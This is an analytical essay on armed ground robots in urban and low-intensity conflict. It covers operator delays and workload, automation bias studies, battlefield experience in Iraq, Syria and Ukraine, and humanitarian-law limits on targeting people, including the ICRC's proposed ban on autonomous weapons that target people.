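Delay is often a small part of the time an operator needs. In an invented example, a person 15 metres from a robot walks towards it at 1.5 metres a second and will reach it in 10 seconds. The robot raises an alert at once, but the operator is busy. At the same moment, a second robot alerts the same operator to another person, also 15 metres away and approaching at the same speed.

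| Step | Time needed | Finished, first robot | Finished, other robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picture reaches the screen | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| The operator switches attention to it | 3 s | 3.5 s | 11.5 s |
| The operator judges what the person is doing | 5 s | 8.5 s | 16.5 s |
| The command reaches the robot | 0.5 s | 9 s | 17 s |

The operator's command reaches the first robot with one second to spare, when the person is 1.5 metres away. The other robot's picture is on the screen for eight seconds while the operator deals with the first, so the answer to the second robot's alert arrives seven seconds after the person has reached that robot.

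A link with no delay would save only one second on the first alert, while having the operator already watching the right screen would save three seconds. A runner at 5 metres a second would cover the 15 metres in 3 seconds, before the operator had finished switching attention. If the people were walking, the robots would have to raise their alerts when the people were at least 25.5 metres away for the operator's answers to both alerts to arrive in time, which may be impossible at a street corner.

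Three seconds to switch attention may also be optimistic. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of people supervising drone fleets, timed pilots who took manual control after a collision warning or a loss of satellite positioning. They needed about 33 seconds, and the study added 5 more for understanding the situation. Drone inspection is a different job, but if switching attention takes 5 seconds instead of 3, the command to the first robot arrives at 11 seconds and is also late.

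By the same timings, the picture delay, the switch of attention and the return of the command take up four of the five seconds allowed for a veto at the imaginary checkpoint. That leaves the operator one second to decide whether the gun should hold fire.

The harm a late answer from the operator can do depends on how the robot behaves in the meantime. If it waits for orders, someone approaching may reach it and damage it or set off a bomb. If it fires by default, it may kill that person before anyone has looked properly. A robot with no soldiers beside it can wait longer than a sentry can, but an army loses that advantage if it programs the robot to defend itself as urgently as a person would.

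### How many robots can one person run?

Armies would like one operator to run several robots, since a robot that needs a full-time driver saves danger but no labour. Engineers estimate the possible number with a measure called *fan-out*, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, built from two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below a chosen standard. *Interaction time* is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give the formula as:

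**fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

The division gives the number of other robots the operator can attend to while the original one runs alone, and adding 1 includes the original. If a robot can run alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4. If it can run alone for only 10 seconds, the fan-out is 10 ÷ 20 + 1 = 1.5, which means the operator can manage only one robot.

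A robot driven remotely by hand has almost no neglect time, the time it can work without attention, so it takes up nearly all of its operator's attention, as Olsen and Goodrich note. They also compare delay with neglect, because a robot waiting for a signal gets no more help than one whose operator is looking elsewhere.

The formula gives an upper bound. In the example with four robots, the operator spends all 80 seconds of each cycle attending to the robots, with no time to think about an unexpected event, talk to a commander or look again at a doubtful picture. The formula also assumes that the robots are alike and work independently. Clutter shortens the time for which an operator can safely ignore a robot, and a crowded market is among the most cluttered places a robot might work. Crandall and colleagues also account for switching between robots, since a robot's performance may keep falling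 while the operator works out what it has been doing.

Measured values vary widely with the task:

- In a search-and-rescue experiment, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan for itself and 1.66 for one that could not.
- Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, studied the idea with simulated robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes their result as a plateau at about eight robots, beyond which extra robots added little, and notes that the plateau probably depends heavily on the task.
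- *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on military swarms, cites earlier work in which one operator commanded eight to twelve robots.

These figures mostly concern robots that search an area or travel to a goal. Such a robot performs well if it keeps moving usefully, and nobody's life depends on how carefully the operator considers its next step. A fan-out of eight therefore doesn't mean that one person could make sound decisions about shooting for eight robots. For those decisions, the interaction time should include all the time the operator needs to judge the target and the people nearby, and there may be no neglect time once somebody suspicious appears.

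Average workload can be just as misleading. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots to handle objects, timed how often one robot needed human help and calculated the workload for an operator supervising ten. The operator would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task, but the paper warns that these averages place no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. On the most demanding task, if requests for help arrived at random, about three in ten would come while the operator was already busy. The laboratory's robots can pause while they wait. In a city, alerts would probably not arrive at random, because an explosion or a running crowd would trigger alerts from several robots at once.

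Operators also get tired. *From One to Many* (2024) found that a task felt harder as the number of active robots rose, particularly in longer sessions. More autonomy doesn't always help. In research on robots for soldiers, Barnes and colleagues found that operators did worse with semi-autonomous ground vehicles than with vehicles they drove directly.

### When software suggests the answer

Software can shorten the operator's five seconds of judgement by proposing an answer, such as "armed" or "hostile". This risks automation bias, Sharkey's reason for rejecting weapons that select a target and ask a person to approve it. The opposite mistake is *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject software's advice when they would do better to follow it.

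Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Each person had to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, they had ten more rounds with 10 or 7 seconds to look at the aircraft. In most of these rounds, after answering, they received advice that the researchers said came from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and people could then change their answer.

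People with the least background in AI changed their answer after the algorithm's advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in a machine and more knowledge makes them careful. Their measure can't fully support that conclusion, because it counts every time people deferred to the algorithm, including when they used it well by taking good advice to correct a wrong answer.

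Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report a newer experiment that separates good advice from bad. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with advice from an algorithm, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group.

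Those percentages make the bias look rarer than it is, because they include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the researchers' statistical model predicts that 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of the public would follow it. The gap could reassure an army somewhat, but cadets would still follow about one wrong recommendation in twelve.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, a doubtful figure that would suggest widespread distrust of algorithms. The paper says it counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted a person's first answer. That should be about half the rounds, since there were two possible answers and the advice was right half the time. But 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions used algorithmic advice, which would give about 524 rounds with algorithmic advice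 in total. The paper counts 516, so it seems to have included nearly all of them. Many of the people who "rejected" correct advice had probably already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

It is also uncertain whether military training explains the cadets' advantage. They scored 77% in the practice rounds, while the young public sample scored 52%, close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets' advantage remained after adjusting for practice scores, but they had also volunteered through a course that offered them bonus points, and the public had taken the survey three years earlier. Encouragingly, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while this information made almost no difference to the public.

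Everyone in these experiments answered before seeing the advice, but a robot's display might draw a red box around a man before the operator has formed an opinion. That could make the suggestion harder to resist. Kahn and colleagues also point out that they measured only cases in which people acted on bad advice. They could not measure what people miss when a machine gives no warning. This matters for an operator supervising several robots, who looks at most screens only after an alert.

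More reliable software doesn't necessarily solve the problem. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. But operators who learn to distrust machines can also be dangerous. When the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Kahn and colleagues say, the crew had rejected a correct identification from the ship's combat system. Operators need to know when the software is likely to be wrong, and they can't learn that from a general instruction to be sceptical.

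### Sandbags in Iraq and lost links in Syria

The US Army sent armed ground robots called SWORDS to Iraq in 2007. They were small tracked machines, related to a bomb-disposal robot, and soldiers aimed and fired their guns remotely. Commanders placed the robots in fixed positions behind sandbags because senior officials were uncomfortable with using them to seek out and shoot enemy fighters. Press reports described the deployment as brief, but the manufacturer's parent company, QinetiQ North America, has said the robots protected a site for six years.

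Keeping the robot in one place behind sandbags made the operator's job much easier. The operator of a stationary robot has a familiar view and a known field of fire, and the soldiers can test the link in advance and learn who normally passes by. But a stationary robot can't follow a patrol through a town, which is much of what an army might want an armed robot to do.

In Syria, Russia tried the Uran-9, a tracked combat vehicle with a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles that a crew operates remotely from another vehicle. In 2018 Andrei Anisimov, of the Russian defence ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute, told a conference that the crew had lost control of the vehicle 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. He said the link worked over only 300 to 500 metres in built-up areas, far less than the designers had intended. He also reported problems with the running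 gear, delays in firing the cannon and sensors that found targets at a much shorter range than planned.

These admissions are more credible than a manufacturer's claims, since a defence ministry researcher had little reason to exaggerate the faults of a Russian weapon. However, they came from early trials and don't show how later versions perform. The short range among buildings is the most useful finding for urban conflict and policing, because walls weaken a radio signal even when nobody is jamming it.

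### Ukraine's robots and their crews

Ukraine now provides far more experience with ground robots than Iraq or Syria did. Its robots completed 7,511 missions in January 2026 and more than four times as many in October, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Most were supply runs. Units earn points to spend on equipment for the successful missions they log, so the system rewards high totals.

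Even the best-known combat robot needed regular human help. During the reported 45-day machine-gun mission, soldiers serviced and reloaded it every 48 hours, according to *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026). The robot was the only system at the position, as an officer said, but people still had to drive, arm and repair it. Oleksandr Yabchanka, a captain in the Da Vinci Wolves battalion, said in Verkkouutiset's Finnish news report *Näin taistelurobotit moukaroivat hyökkääjää* that each robot needs a crew, and that his side had so far reduced the risk to its soldiers but not their number.

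Mint's *Unmanned frontline* reports that Ukraine's Third Army Corps aims to replace about a third of its front-line troops with unmanned systems by the end of 2026, though limits on mobility and production will keep infantry necessary. If the crew needed for each robot doesn't shrink, a corps that replaces soldiers with robots will still need many operators, and the temptation to give each of them several machines will grow.

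In Verkkouutiset's *Etulinjassa on pian maarobottien ruuhkia*, Kyrylo Veres, who commands a Ukrainian unmanned-systems regiment, calls communications equipment a significant bottleneck for ground robots. He says the chance of losing a robot can reach about 90% on some routes, so his side uses robots to evacuate the wounded only as a last resort. He estimates that a technician stood close to the robot in about 70% of the Russian cases his side has observed. An operator that close may see more than a distant one, but he loses much of the protection the robot was meant to provide.

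One episode suggests that operators can use the time a robot gives them. Newsit's *Ουκρανία* (2026) quotes President Volodymyr Zelensky as saying in April 2026 that ground robots and drones had captured an enemy position without infantry and that its defenders had surrendered. If his account is accurate, somebody watching a screen recognised the surrender and held fire. But Zelensky was promoting Ukraine's robots, and one reported success does not show how often operators miss a surrender.

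Several of these lessons apply to low-intensity conflict, where a robot will also need a crew, a dependable link and frequent maintenance. Its operator can also wait in situations where a frightened soldier might shoot. The link may be harder to maintain among tall buildings than in open country.

Other lessons from Ukraine don't transfer. Near the front, aerial drones make movement so dangerous that few civilians are likely to be about, so an operator who sees somebody moving towards a position has some reason to suspect that it's a soldier. In a town under occupation or police control, nearly everybody the operator sees is a civilian. A guard there may watch harmless people for weeks before anything happens, while front-line crews expect an attack at any time. Ukrainian forces accept heavy losses of robots because the alternative is to lose soldiers, but a police force that lost nine robots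 in ten would stop sending them. Ukraine's mission totals are therefore good evidence that remote operation works mechanically on a large scale, but very little evidence of how well an operator would judge people in a busy street.

### Does jamming make autonomy necessary?

Remote operation depends on the link, and an enemy can attack the link by *jamming*, which means drowning the signal in radio noise. Hepworth and colleagues used this weakness to argue for command in place of control. Others draw a stronger conclusion, that weapons must be able to select and attack targets by themselves. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

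1. An enemy can cut the link between a robot and its operator.
2. Without the link, no person can make decisions for the robot.
3. A robot that receives no decisions cannot carry out its mission.
4. The mission, including any use of force, is too important to interrupt.
5. The robot must therefore be able to select and engage targets without a person.

Enemies can cut the link between operator and robot, but how often they succeed depends on the equipment on both sides. Insurgents and criminals may own jammers, but few can match a national army's electronic warfare units. Kirichenko reports that ground robots are harder to jam than aerial drones. Control by cable avoids jamming, and Srugim's *צבא של רובוטים* (2026), an Israeli news report, describes a version of Ukraine's Ratel X robot that carries drones controlled through optical fibre for this reason. Cables can snag or break, especially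 in streets with traffic. Even so, jamming alone doesn't make autonomous firing the only option.

People can decide beforehand what a robot should do when it loses contact, since nobody can make a new decision for it then. The robot can stop and wait, go back along its route until the signal returns, or continue to a destination that somebody has already chosen. Olsen and Goodrich describe a very simple robot that drives in one direction, stops at the first obstacle and waits for instructions. The Ukrainian robot that followed a preset route for nearly 20 kilometres was far more capable, but neither robot had to be given the power to choose targets.

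Most of Ukraine's robot missions are supply runs, which a robot can finish without a link if it can drive autonomously. The claim that a robot cannot carry out its mission without a link therefore confuses driving with firing. It holds mainly for armed robots whose mission is to shoot at people or objects that nobody has identified in advance. Those robots should not fire once the link fails, even if they keep driving.

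A robot that stops and holds fire when it loses its link is an easy target in the open, and the enemy may capture it along with its weapon. Once attackers learn that jamming disarms the gun, they will jam it before they advance, and soldiers relying on it for cover could die. The Uran-9's 17 brief losses of control would each have meant a pause of up to a minute, which hardly matters when a robot is inspecting a bag but is a very long time in a firefight. In a war between armies, these risks are a serious argument for weapons that can act alone against tanks or incoming rockets.

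The argument for letting an armed robot keep choosing targets after everybody has lost sight of them is much weaker in low-intensity conflict. A patrol or police unit can usually withdraw, call for help, or post an officer with an ordinary rifle behind a wall. Keeping order in a market is rarely urgent enough to require such autonomy. If the robot is guarding only itself, waiting risks only the loss of the robot.

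Jamming would also remove the safeguard that usually makes autonomy sound acceptable. Under supervised autonomy, a person watches the machine and can stop it, but the stop command travels over the same link that is being jammed. Once that link fails, a weapon at Level 4 on Sharkey's scale moves to Level 5. Defending autonomous firing as an answer to jamming therefore means defending fire that nobody can call off, however closely the weapon was supervised before the signal was lost.

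Insurgents often benefit when soldiers kill civilians, so a group with a cheap jammer could exploit a rule that lets a robot fire by itself after losing contact. It might switch the jammer on when a crowd was approaching the robot. If the robot held fire instead, jamming would only leave it stationary. The rule also has to cover the time before the robot recognises that it has lost contact. If its software waits three seconds before declaring the link dead, a gun in the middle of a burst could fire about 30 more rounds. A trigger that works only while the operator's signal keeps arriving would shorten that delay, but a noisy link would then interrupt some shots that the operator had good reason to fire.

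## Telling fighters from civilians in a city

The operator of an armed robot has to know whether the law permits an attack on the person on the screen. In an armed conflict, that depends mainly on who the person is and what they are doing. A camera on a city street often shows neither, even when the picture is sharp and the link is unbroken.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Humanitarian law limits every attack in three ways. *Distinction* requires soldiers to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precautions* are the steps that people who plan or carry out an attack must take to spare civilians. They must verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce the harm as far as is feasible, give a warning where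 circumstances permit, and stay ready to call off the attack.

Suppose a gunman fires at a patrol from a flat above a bakery. He is a lawful target, so shooting at him satisfies distinction. A rocket that brought the building down on twenty customers would probably be disproportionate. If the patrol can take cover until the customers leave, the duty to take precautions may require it to do so.

In a war between armies, soldiers tell fighters from civilians largely by their uniforms. An insurgent dresses like his neighbours, lives among them and may have an ordinary job, so soldiers have to judge him by his conduct, which is also ambiguous. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Soldiers may attack him during the theft if he is stealing them to help the enemy, but he keeps his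 protection as a civilian if he is stealing them to sell for his own profit. When soldiers are in doubt, Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on wars between states, requires them to presume that a person is a civilian.

### The man with a rifle, the lookout and the farmer

Someone whose continuing job in an armed group is to fight counts as a member of that group, and the other side may attack him even when he is resting. Everyone else is a civilian, whom soldiers may attack only while that civilian takes a direct part in the hostilities. No treaty defines "direct part", so the ICRC proposed a test in its *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009). The guidance is influential but not binding. A civilian's act must meet all three of its conditions:

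- *Threshold of harm.* The act is likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects.
- *Direct causation.* The harm follows directly from the act, or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part. Every Casualty Counts' *Civilians participating in hostilities* explains this as harm caused "in one step".
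- *Belligerent nexus.* The act is designed to cause that harm in support of one side and to the detriment of the other.

The test matters for the man with a rifle near the patrol if he is not a member of an armed group. If he is on his way to join an ambush, he meets all three conditions until he has finished and gone home. If he is guarding a shop from looters, his act has no belligerent nexus. The ICRC concedes that the distinction can be hard to draw, since a civilian contractor who defends a military depot takes part in hostilities if the attackers are the enemy but not if they are thieves.

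A lookout can take part in an attack without carrying a weapon. A man on a corner might telephone to say that a patrol has turned into his street. If gunmen are waiting for that call, he is passing on targeting information for an attack, which the ICRC counts as military harm, and the causal link is direct because the call is an integral part of the ambush. If he is telling his sister to bring her children indoors, he is not taking part in hostilities at all. If he is noting the patrol's habits for somebody who might use them one day, his conduct probably fails the condition of direct causation. Unless the soldiers can listen to the call, they cannot tell these cases apart from a picture of him on the telephone.

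The farmer kneeling beside a road at dusk with a spade would meet all three conditions if he were burying a bomb for an armed group, but none if he were clearing a ditch. The case is harder if he is clearing a ditch today but buried a bomb last week and may bury another next week. Under the ICRC's guidance, soldiers may arrest him but may not attack him, because direct participation means a specific hostile act, including its preparation, and not a person's record or likely future conduct. The ICRC reasons that soldiers can't reliably know whether someone who is doing nothing hostile has fought repeatedly and intends to fight again, and that they would kill civilians by mistake if they acted on such guesses.

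Critics of the guidance object that a man who farms by day and fights by night regains his protection from attack every morning. The ICRC itself cites an Israeli Supreme Court judgment that supports a longer loss of protection for people who fight repeatedly. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, objects that the test gives humanitarian concerns too much weight against military necessity. Van Der Toorn (2010), in *'Direct participation in hostilities'*, applies the guidance to Afghanistan, where soldiers struggled to tell peaceful civilians from irregular fighters.

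The critics' concern about fairness to soldiers, who may meet the same bomb-layer repeatedly, is reasonable. But a broader test would make more people lawful targets without making them easier to recognise. An operator would need to know the farmer's history, which a robot's camera doesn't record, as well as what he was doing with the spade.

### Two fighters among a thousand passers-by

An autonomous weapon selects targets using a *target profile*, the set of sensor readings it treats as a target. The profile of a tank can include its shape, its heat and the noise of its engine. The profile of a fighter without a uniform can include far fewer features that distinguish the fighter from a civilian.

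Even a very good detector would struggle in a city. Suppose software flags 95% of fighters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Suppose also that it is used on both a shopping street, where 2 of every 1,000 people are fighters, and a stretch of front line, where 800 of every 1,000 are.

| | Shopping street | Front line |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters among 1,000 people | 2 | 800 |
| Fighters flagged | 1.9 | 760 |
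| Civilians flagged | 10 | 2 |
| Share of flagged people who are fighters | 16% | 99.7% |

On the shopping street, the software flags about 12 people and is wrong about 10 of them. It is equally good at telling fighters from civilians in both places, but the *base rate*, the share of fighters in the crowd, is different. When nearly everybody is a civilian, the small percentage of civilians it flags by mistake outnumbers the fighters it flags, even though it catches almost all of them.

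Making the software more sensitive hardly helps. If it flagged every fighter on the street, the share of correct flags would rise only to 17%. For 95% of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 10,000, a hundredfold improvement.

A human check helps more, but not enough. If a reviewer clears nine out of ten wrongly flagged civilians and never clears a fighter, about one civilian remains for every two fighters, so a third of the people the reviewer approves as targets are civilians. Automation bias would probably increase that share.

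These figures are invented, and in one respect they make the software look better than it would be. Sensors detect a rifle, a way of moving or a patch of heat, not whether someone is a fighter, and a shop guard can carry the same rifle as an ambusher. The software would also misidentify the same people every day, such as guards and off-duty police officers. The same calculation applies to matching faces against a list of known fighters.

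The front-line column is closer to Ukraine than to any occupied town. Even there, the operator of the robot that held a position for 45 days relied on drones as well as the robot's cameras. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) reports that the drones watched the intersection continuously and relayed enemy movements to the operator.

### Surrender to a robot

On the front line, 99.7% of the people flagged are fighters, but some fighters are not lawful targets. Soldiers may not attack anyone who is *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight because of surrender, wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. If 100 of the 800 fighters were *hors de combat* and the software could not tell, it would flag 95 of them. Including the two civilians, about one in eight of the people flagged would not be a lawful target.

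Recognising surrender is hard partly because the law prescribes no single sign for it. The ICRC notes that France and Belgium, among others, treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. In sensor data, a soldier bending to lay down his weapon can look much like one about to raise it. Wounded people may lie still, wave their arms in pain or crawl towards the enemy for help, and a lawful target can become a protected person within seconds.

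Robots have nevertheless taken prisoners in Ukraine. Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won’t* (2026) traces the success that President Zelensky publicised in April 2026 to an operation by the 3rd Assault Brigade in July 2025. According to the brigade, aerial drones and ground robots carrying explosives attacked a Russian position. As another robot approached the ruined dugout, the survivors announced their surrender to avoid being blown up. Drones then led them to Ukrainian lines. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (2025) quotes the brigade as saying that the position had withstood two earlier assaults by other units.

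In January 2026, three more Russian soldiers surrendered to an armed robot near Lyman. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* describes a video from the manufacturer, DevDroid, in which the soldiers approach one by one, take off their gear and lie down. The article calls the robot autonomous, but the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* describes it as remotely piloted, which is more plausible given how these robots usually work. The Lowy article also reports the Ukrainian defence minister's claim that more than 100 Russians surrendered that winter thanks to unmanned systems, a category that includes aerial drones. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* points out that Russian soldiers had been surrendering to aerial drones for years.

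These episodes are fairly good evidence that an operator can recognise a surrender through a camera and hold back. They are no evidence that software can do the same, because an operator was probably watching each time. Ground robots still need an operator's constant attention because they navigate poorly, according to an analyst quoted by Defense One. The failure rate is unknown, because brigades and manufacturers publish videos of prisoners, but hardly anyone would publish a video of a robot exploding beside a man with his hands up.

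One Ukrainian robot maker admitted that it had not expected soldiers to surrender to its machines, according to Charter 97's *Ukrainian Robots Take Russians Captive On Their Own* (2026). The July operation needed flying drones to escort the prisoners, since a robot full of explosives can refrain from detonating but can do little else for someone who surrenders. If a wounded man cannot walk behind a drone, people have to fetch him.

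In a city, an operator would also have to read the gestures of civilians, who have no reason to surrender because they are not fighting. A civilian who doesn't know that a machine is aiming at her will give no signal.

### Guns on the Korean and Gaza borders

Armies have dealt with the base-rate problem mainly by putting automated guns where civilians are not supposed to be. The ICRC observes that most autonomous weapons now in use operate where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of these weapons are fixed in place, and a person supervises almost all of them.

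In the 2000s, a Samsung company developed the SGR-A1, a sentry gun meant for South Korea's border with North Korea. Its cameras detect people at long range. Published accounts disagree about whether it can fire without a human command, and its maker has denied that it can. Before the war that began in 2023, Israel installed machine guns in small fortified towers on the Gaza border. Soldiers aimed and fired them from a control room.

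The Korean gun operates in an easier setting than a city. The demilitarised zone is about four kilometres wide, and both sides keep almost all civilians out of it, so anyone who walks across at night is quite likely to be a soldier. But some North Korean soldiers cross to defect, and a gun that treated every crossing as an attack would kill people trying to surrender.

Israel declared a strip of land on the Gaza side of the border off limits, and the strip's width changed over the years. It contained farmland and people lived close to it, so farmers, scrap collectors and protesters had reasons to enter. Unlike the Korean zone, it was never nearly empty. An operator who assumed that anyone in the strip was a fighter would often have been wrong.

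Entering an exclusion zone also doesn't make a civilian a lawful target. A farmer who crosses a line to reach his field meets none of the ICRC's three conditions. The zone helps by reducing the number of civilians a gun might hit and giving soldiers time to challenge a stranger, but a patrol in a town has neither advantage.

### Arkin's argument for robots that hold fire

Some researchers expect robots to protect civilians better than soldiers do. The best-known advocate is Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. He argues that a frightened soldier has a strong reason to shoot early, because if a man reaches into his jacket and the soldier waits to see what comes out, the soldier may die. A robot that waits risks only itself, so its designers can require much more certainty before it fires, or make it hold fire until it is shot at. The robot may then have time to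 see that the man was reaching for a telephone.

Arkin adds that a machine feels no panic or desire for revenge. He compares robots with real soldiers, some of whom commit crimes. He thinks that if robots killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, armies might have a duty to use them. He did not claim that existing robots were good enough.

McLain (2018), in *Full-Auto Teddy Bear*, starts from the same premise but suggests that autonomous machines should use non-lethal force, because killing in combat rests on the assumption that a human must defend himself to the death, which a robot need not do. In his scenarios, robots guard buildings that soldiers have already cleared, or move civilians out of a unit's way. He argues that because the effects would be reversible, a robot might act on less certainty than a lethal weapon needs.

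McLain's proposal would probably save lives, but the base rate is a problem for it too. On the shopping street, a robot that acted on every flag would use force against five civilians for every fighter. Non-lethal weapons sometimes kill, and the law restricts several of them more tightly in combat than in policing.

Arkin is right that fear makes people shoot too early and that a robot can give them time. But a robot that waits ten seconds and still cannot tell a guard from an ambusher must either shoot on a guess or never shoot, and an army is unlikely to buy an armed robot that never shoots.

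Armies might not use the extra time, either. A robot beside a patrol also protects the soldiers, so waiting to fire puts their lives at risk. An army tired of losing expensive machines may also program them to fire sooner. Arkin describes what a cautious army could do and doesn't predict what a particular army will do.

A robot would not kill prisoners out of anger, as some soldiers do, but it also would not feel the pity that leads others to spare a boy with a rifle whom they could lawfully shoot. Its lack of emotion would not prevent the many unlawful killings that begin with bad intelligence or a commander's order, because it would act on either.

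The argument supports remote operation as much as it supports autonomy. The operator of a remotely fired gun sits behind a wall or miles away, and he can wait to see that the man in the street is holding a telephone because the man cannot hurt him. The benefit comes from keeping the soldier out of danger, and a remote operator can still decide whether to fire.

The remaining case for autonomy is narrower. A remote operator can still be angry about a friend's death, and he can be tired, react too late or lose contact with the robot. Software avoids some of those failures. But to justify letting it select people as targets, Arkin's supporters would have to show that it makes fewer wrongful attacks than a protected operator, not just fewer than a terrified soldier in a doorway.

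### The ICRC's case against autonomous weapons that target people

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest. Its position paper, first published in October 2025 and reissued that December, sets out the legal reasoning. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposes treaty wording. States negotiate on autonomous weapons in this group under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

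The proposed ban would cover weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any other weapon whose target profile represents people. A separate clause would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targeting *military objectives by nature*, meaning things that are military in themselves, such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships.

The main legal reason is that, in the ICRC's view, each strike an autonomous weapon makes on a person is a separate attack that begins when someone activates the weapon. Whoever activates it must therefore judge in advance that every possible strike will be lawful, whoever the target turns out to be, over the whole area and period of operation. An officer could perhaps do this for a gun that shoots at incoming shells, but not at the imaginary checkpoint, where he cannot know who will cross the line.

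The ICRC warns that if such weapons operated in swarms or otherwise on a large scale, they could kill every fighter who had already surrendered or collapsed. Depending on how an army used them, this might break the ban on *denial of quarter*, which means fighting on the basis that nobody will be spared.

The duty to take precautions is a further reason to prefer a person at the controls. The ICRC argues that an army cannot excuse a missing precaution by saying its autonomous weapon was too fast for anyone to intervene. If a remotely operated gun was available and would have let a person stop the attack, the law may have required the army to use it. This argument is especially strong in a town, where a patrol that has a robot with an automatic mode will usually also have a manual one.

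According to the working paper, once manufacturers sell weapons that select people as targets, armed groups may copy or modify them and police forces may adopt them, although human rights law permits force only as a last resort. Experience with landmines, which are crude autonomous weapons, supports this concern. States restricted them in 1980 and 1996 with rules on fencing, monitoring and self-destruction. Most states then decided that these rules were insufficient and in 1997 banned mines that a person sets off. The ICRC would prefer states to ban weapons that select people as targets before those weapons become common.

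The clause on military objectives by nature is there because other objects can change status quickly. A bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but an hour later it may be taking children to school. Soldiers often drive the same kind of utility truck as fleeing families. A tank remains a military object no matter who is inside, and it is harder to mistake for anything else.

Arkin objects that a permanent ban would lead to more civilian deaths, because it would outlaw future machines that distinguished fighters from civilians better than people do. Other opponents say the ban is too broad because some battlefields contain no civilians. The ICRC answers that fighters may surrender even in an empty desert. A defender of autonomy could reply that shells and bombs also kill people who are trying to surrender. The law permits artillery fire on a trench even though gunners cannot see everyone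 in it who is surrendering.

The comparison with artillery challenges the ICRC's position but doesn't quite refute it. A gunner fires at a particular trench at a particular moment, and his commander can stop the firing if someone raises a white flag. A weapon that waits for the next person to appear may meet somebody whose situation nobody considered. But if the autonomous weapon operated for only two minutes over one trench, the difference would be small, and a flat ban would still treat it very differently from artillery.

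Restricting the remaining autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, would still endanger people, because a tank has a crew. The crew may be wounded or trying to surrender, and the weapon will not detect this. The ICRC claims only that the restriction makes hitting something protected much less likely, which is true. Armies may also complain that it favours insurgents, who own few tanks and drive pickup trucks. In low-intensity conflict, autonomous weapons could then be used for little except shooting down rockets, mortar shells and drones.

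The restriction closely follows the share of fighters among the people present, though an army might call it a disadvantage. An autonomous weapon is most likely to select the wrong target where fighters and their vehicles look like everyone else, and remote operation is usually available there. The case for a ban is therefore strongest in towns under occupation or facing insurgency. In a war between armies on unpopulated ground, the case depends more on concerns about surrender, the spread of the weapons and the practical value of a simple rule. The ICRC finds lawful use against people "difficult to envisage" in realistic combat, a weaker claim than that existing law already forbids every such use.

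### Explosive vehicles in Gaza City

Neither proposal would affect a weapon that people control throughout, even though people can use such a weapon unlawfully. During its war in Gaza, Israel converted old M113 armoured personnel carriers into crewless bombs. Rami Abu Zbida, a Palestinian researcher, told The National (2025) that the army drove and detonated them remotely among buildings before its infantry advanced. By his account, a person chose where each vehicle went and when it exploded, so these vehicles belong at Level 1 on Sharkey's scale. The fighting was far from low-intensity, but it took place in a dense city with hundreds of thousands of civilians.

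A Reuters investigation published by Malay Mail (2026) found that Israel used the vehicles widely in Gaza City in the weeks before the ceasefire of 10 October 2025. Three military experts estimated that each carried one to three tonnes of explosives. The blast could be nearly as powerful as that of a 2,000-pound bomb and might bring down a building of several storeys. Satellite images showed about 650 buildings destroyed in and around two districts in six weeks, but air strikes and bulldozers also contributed. Reuters could confirm the wreckage of only two or so exploded carriers. Gaza's civil defence spokesman said there had been hundreds of such explosions. Israel's military did not answer a question about the number.

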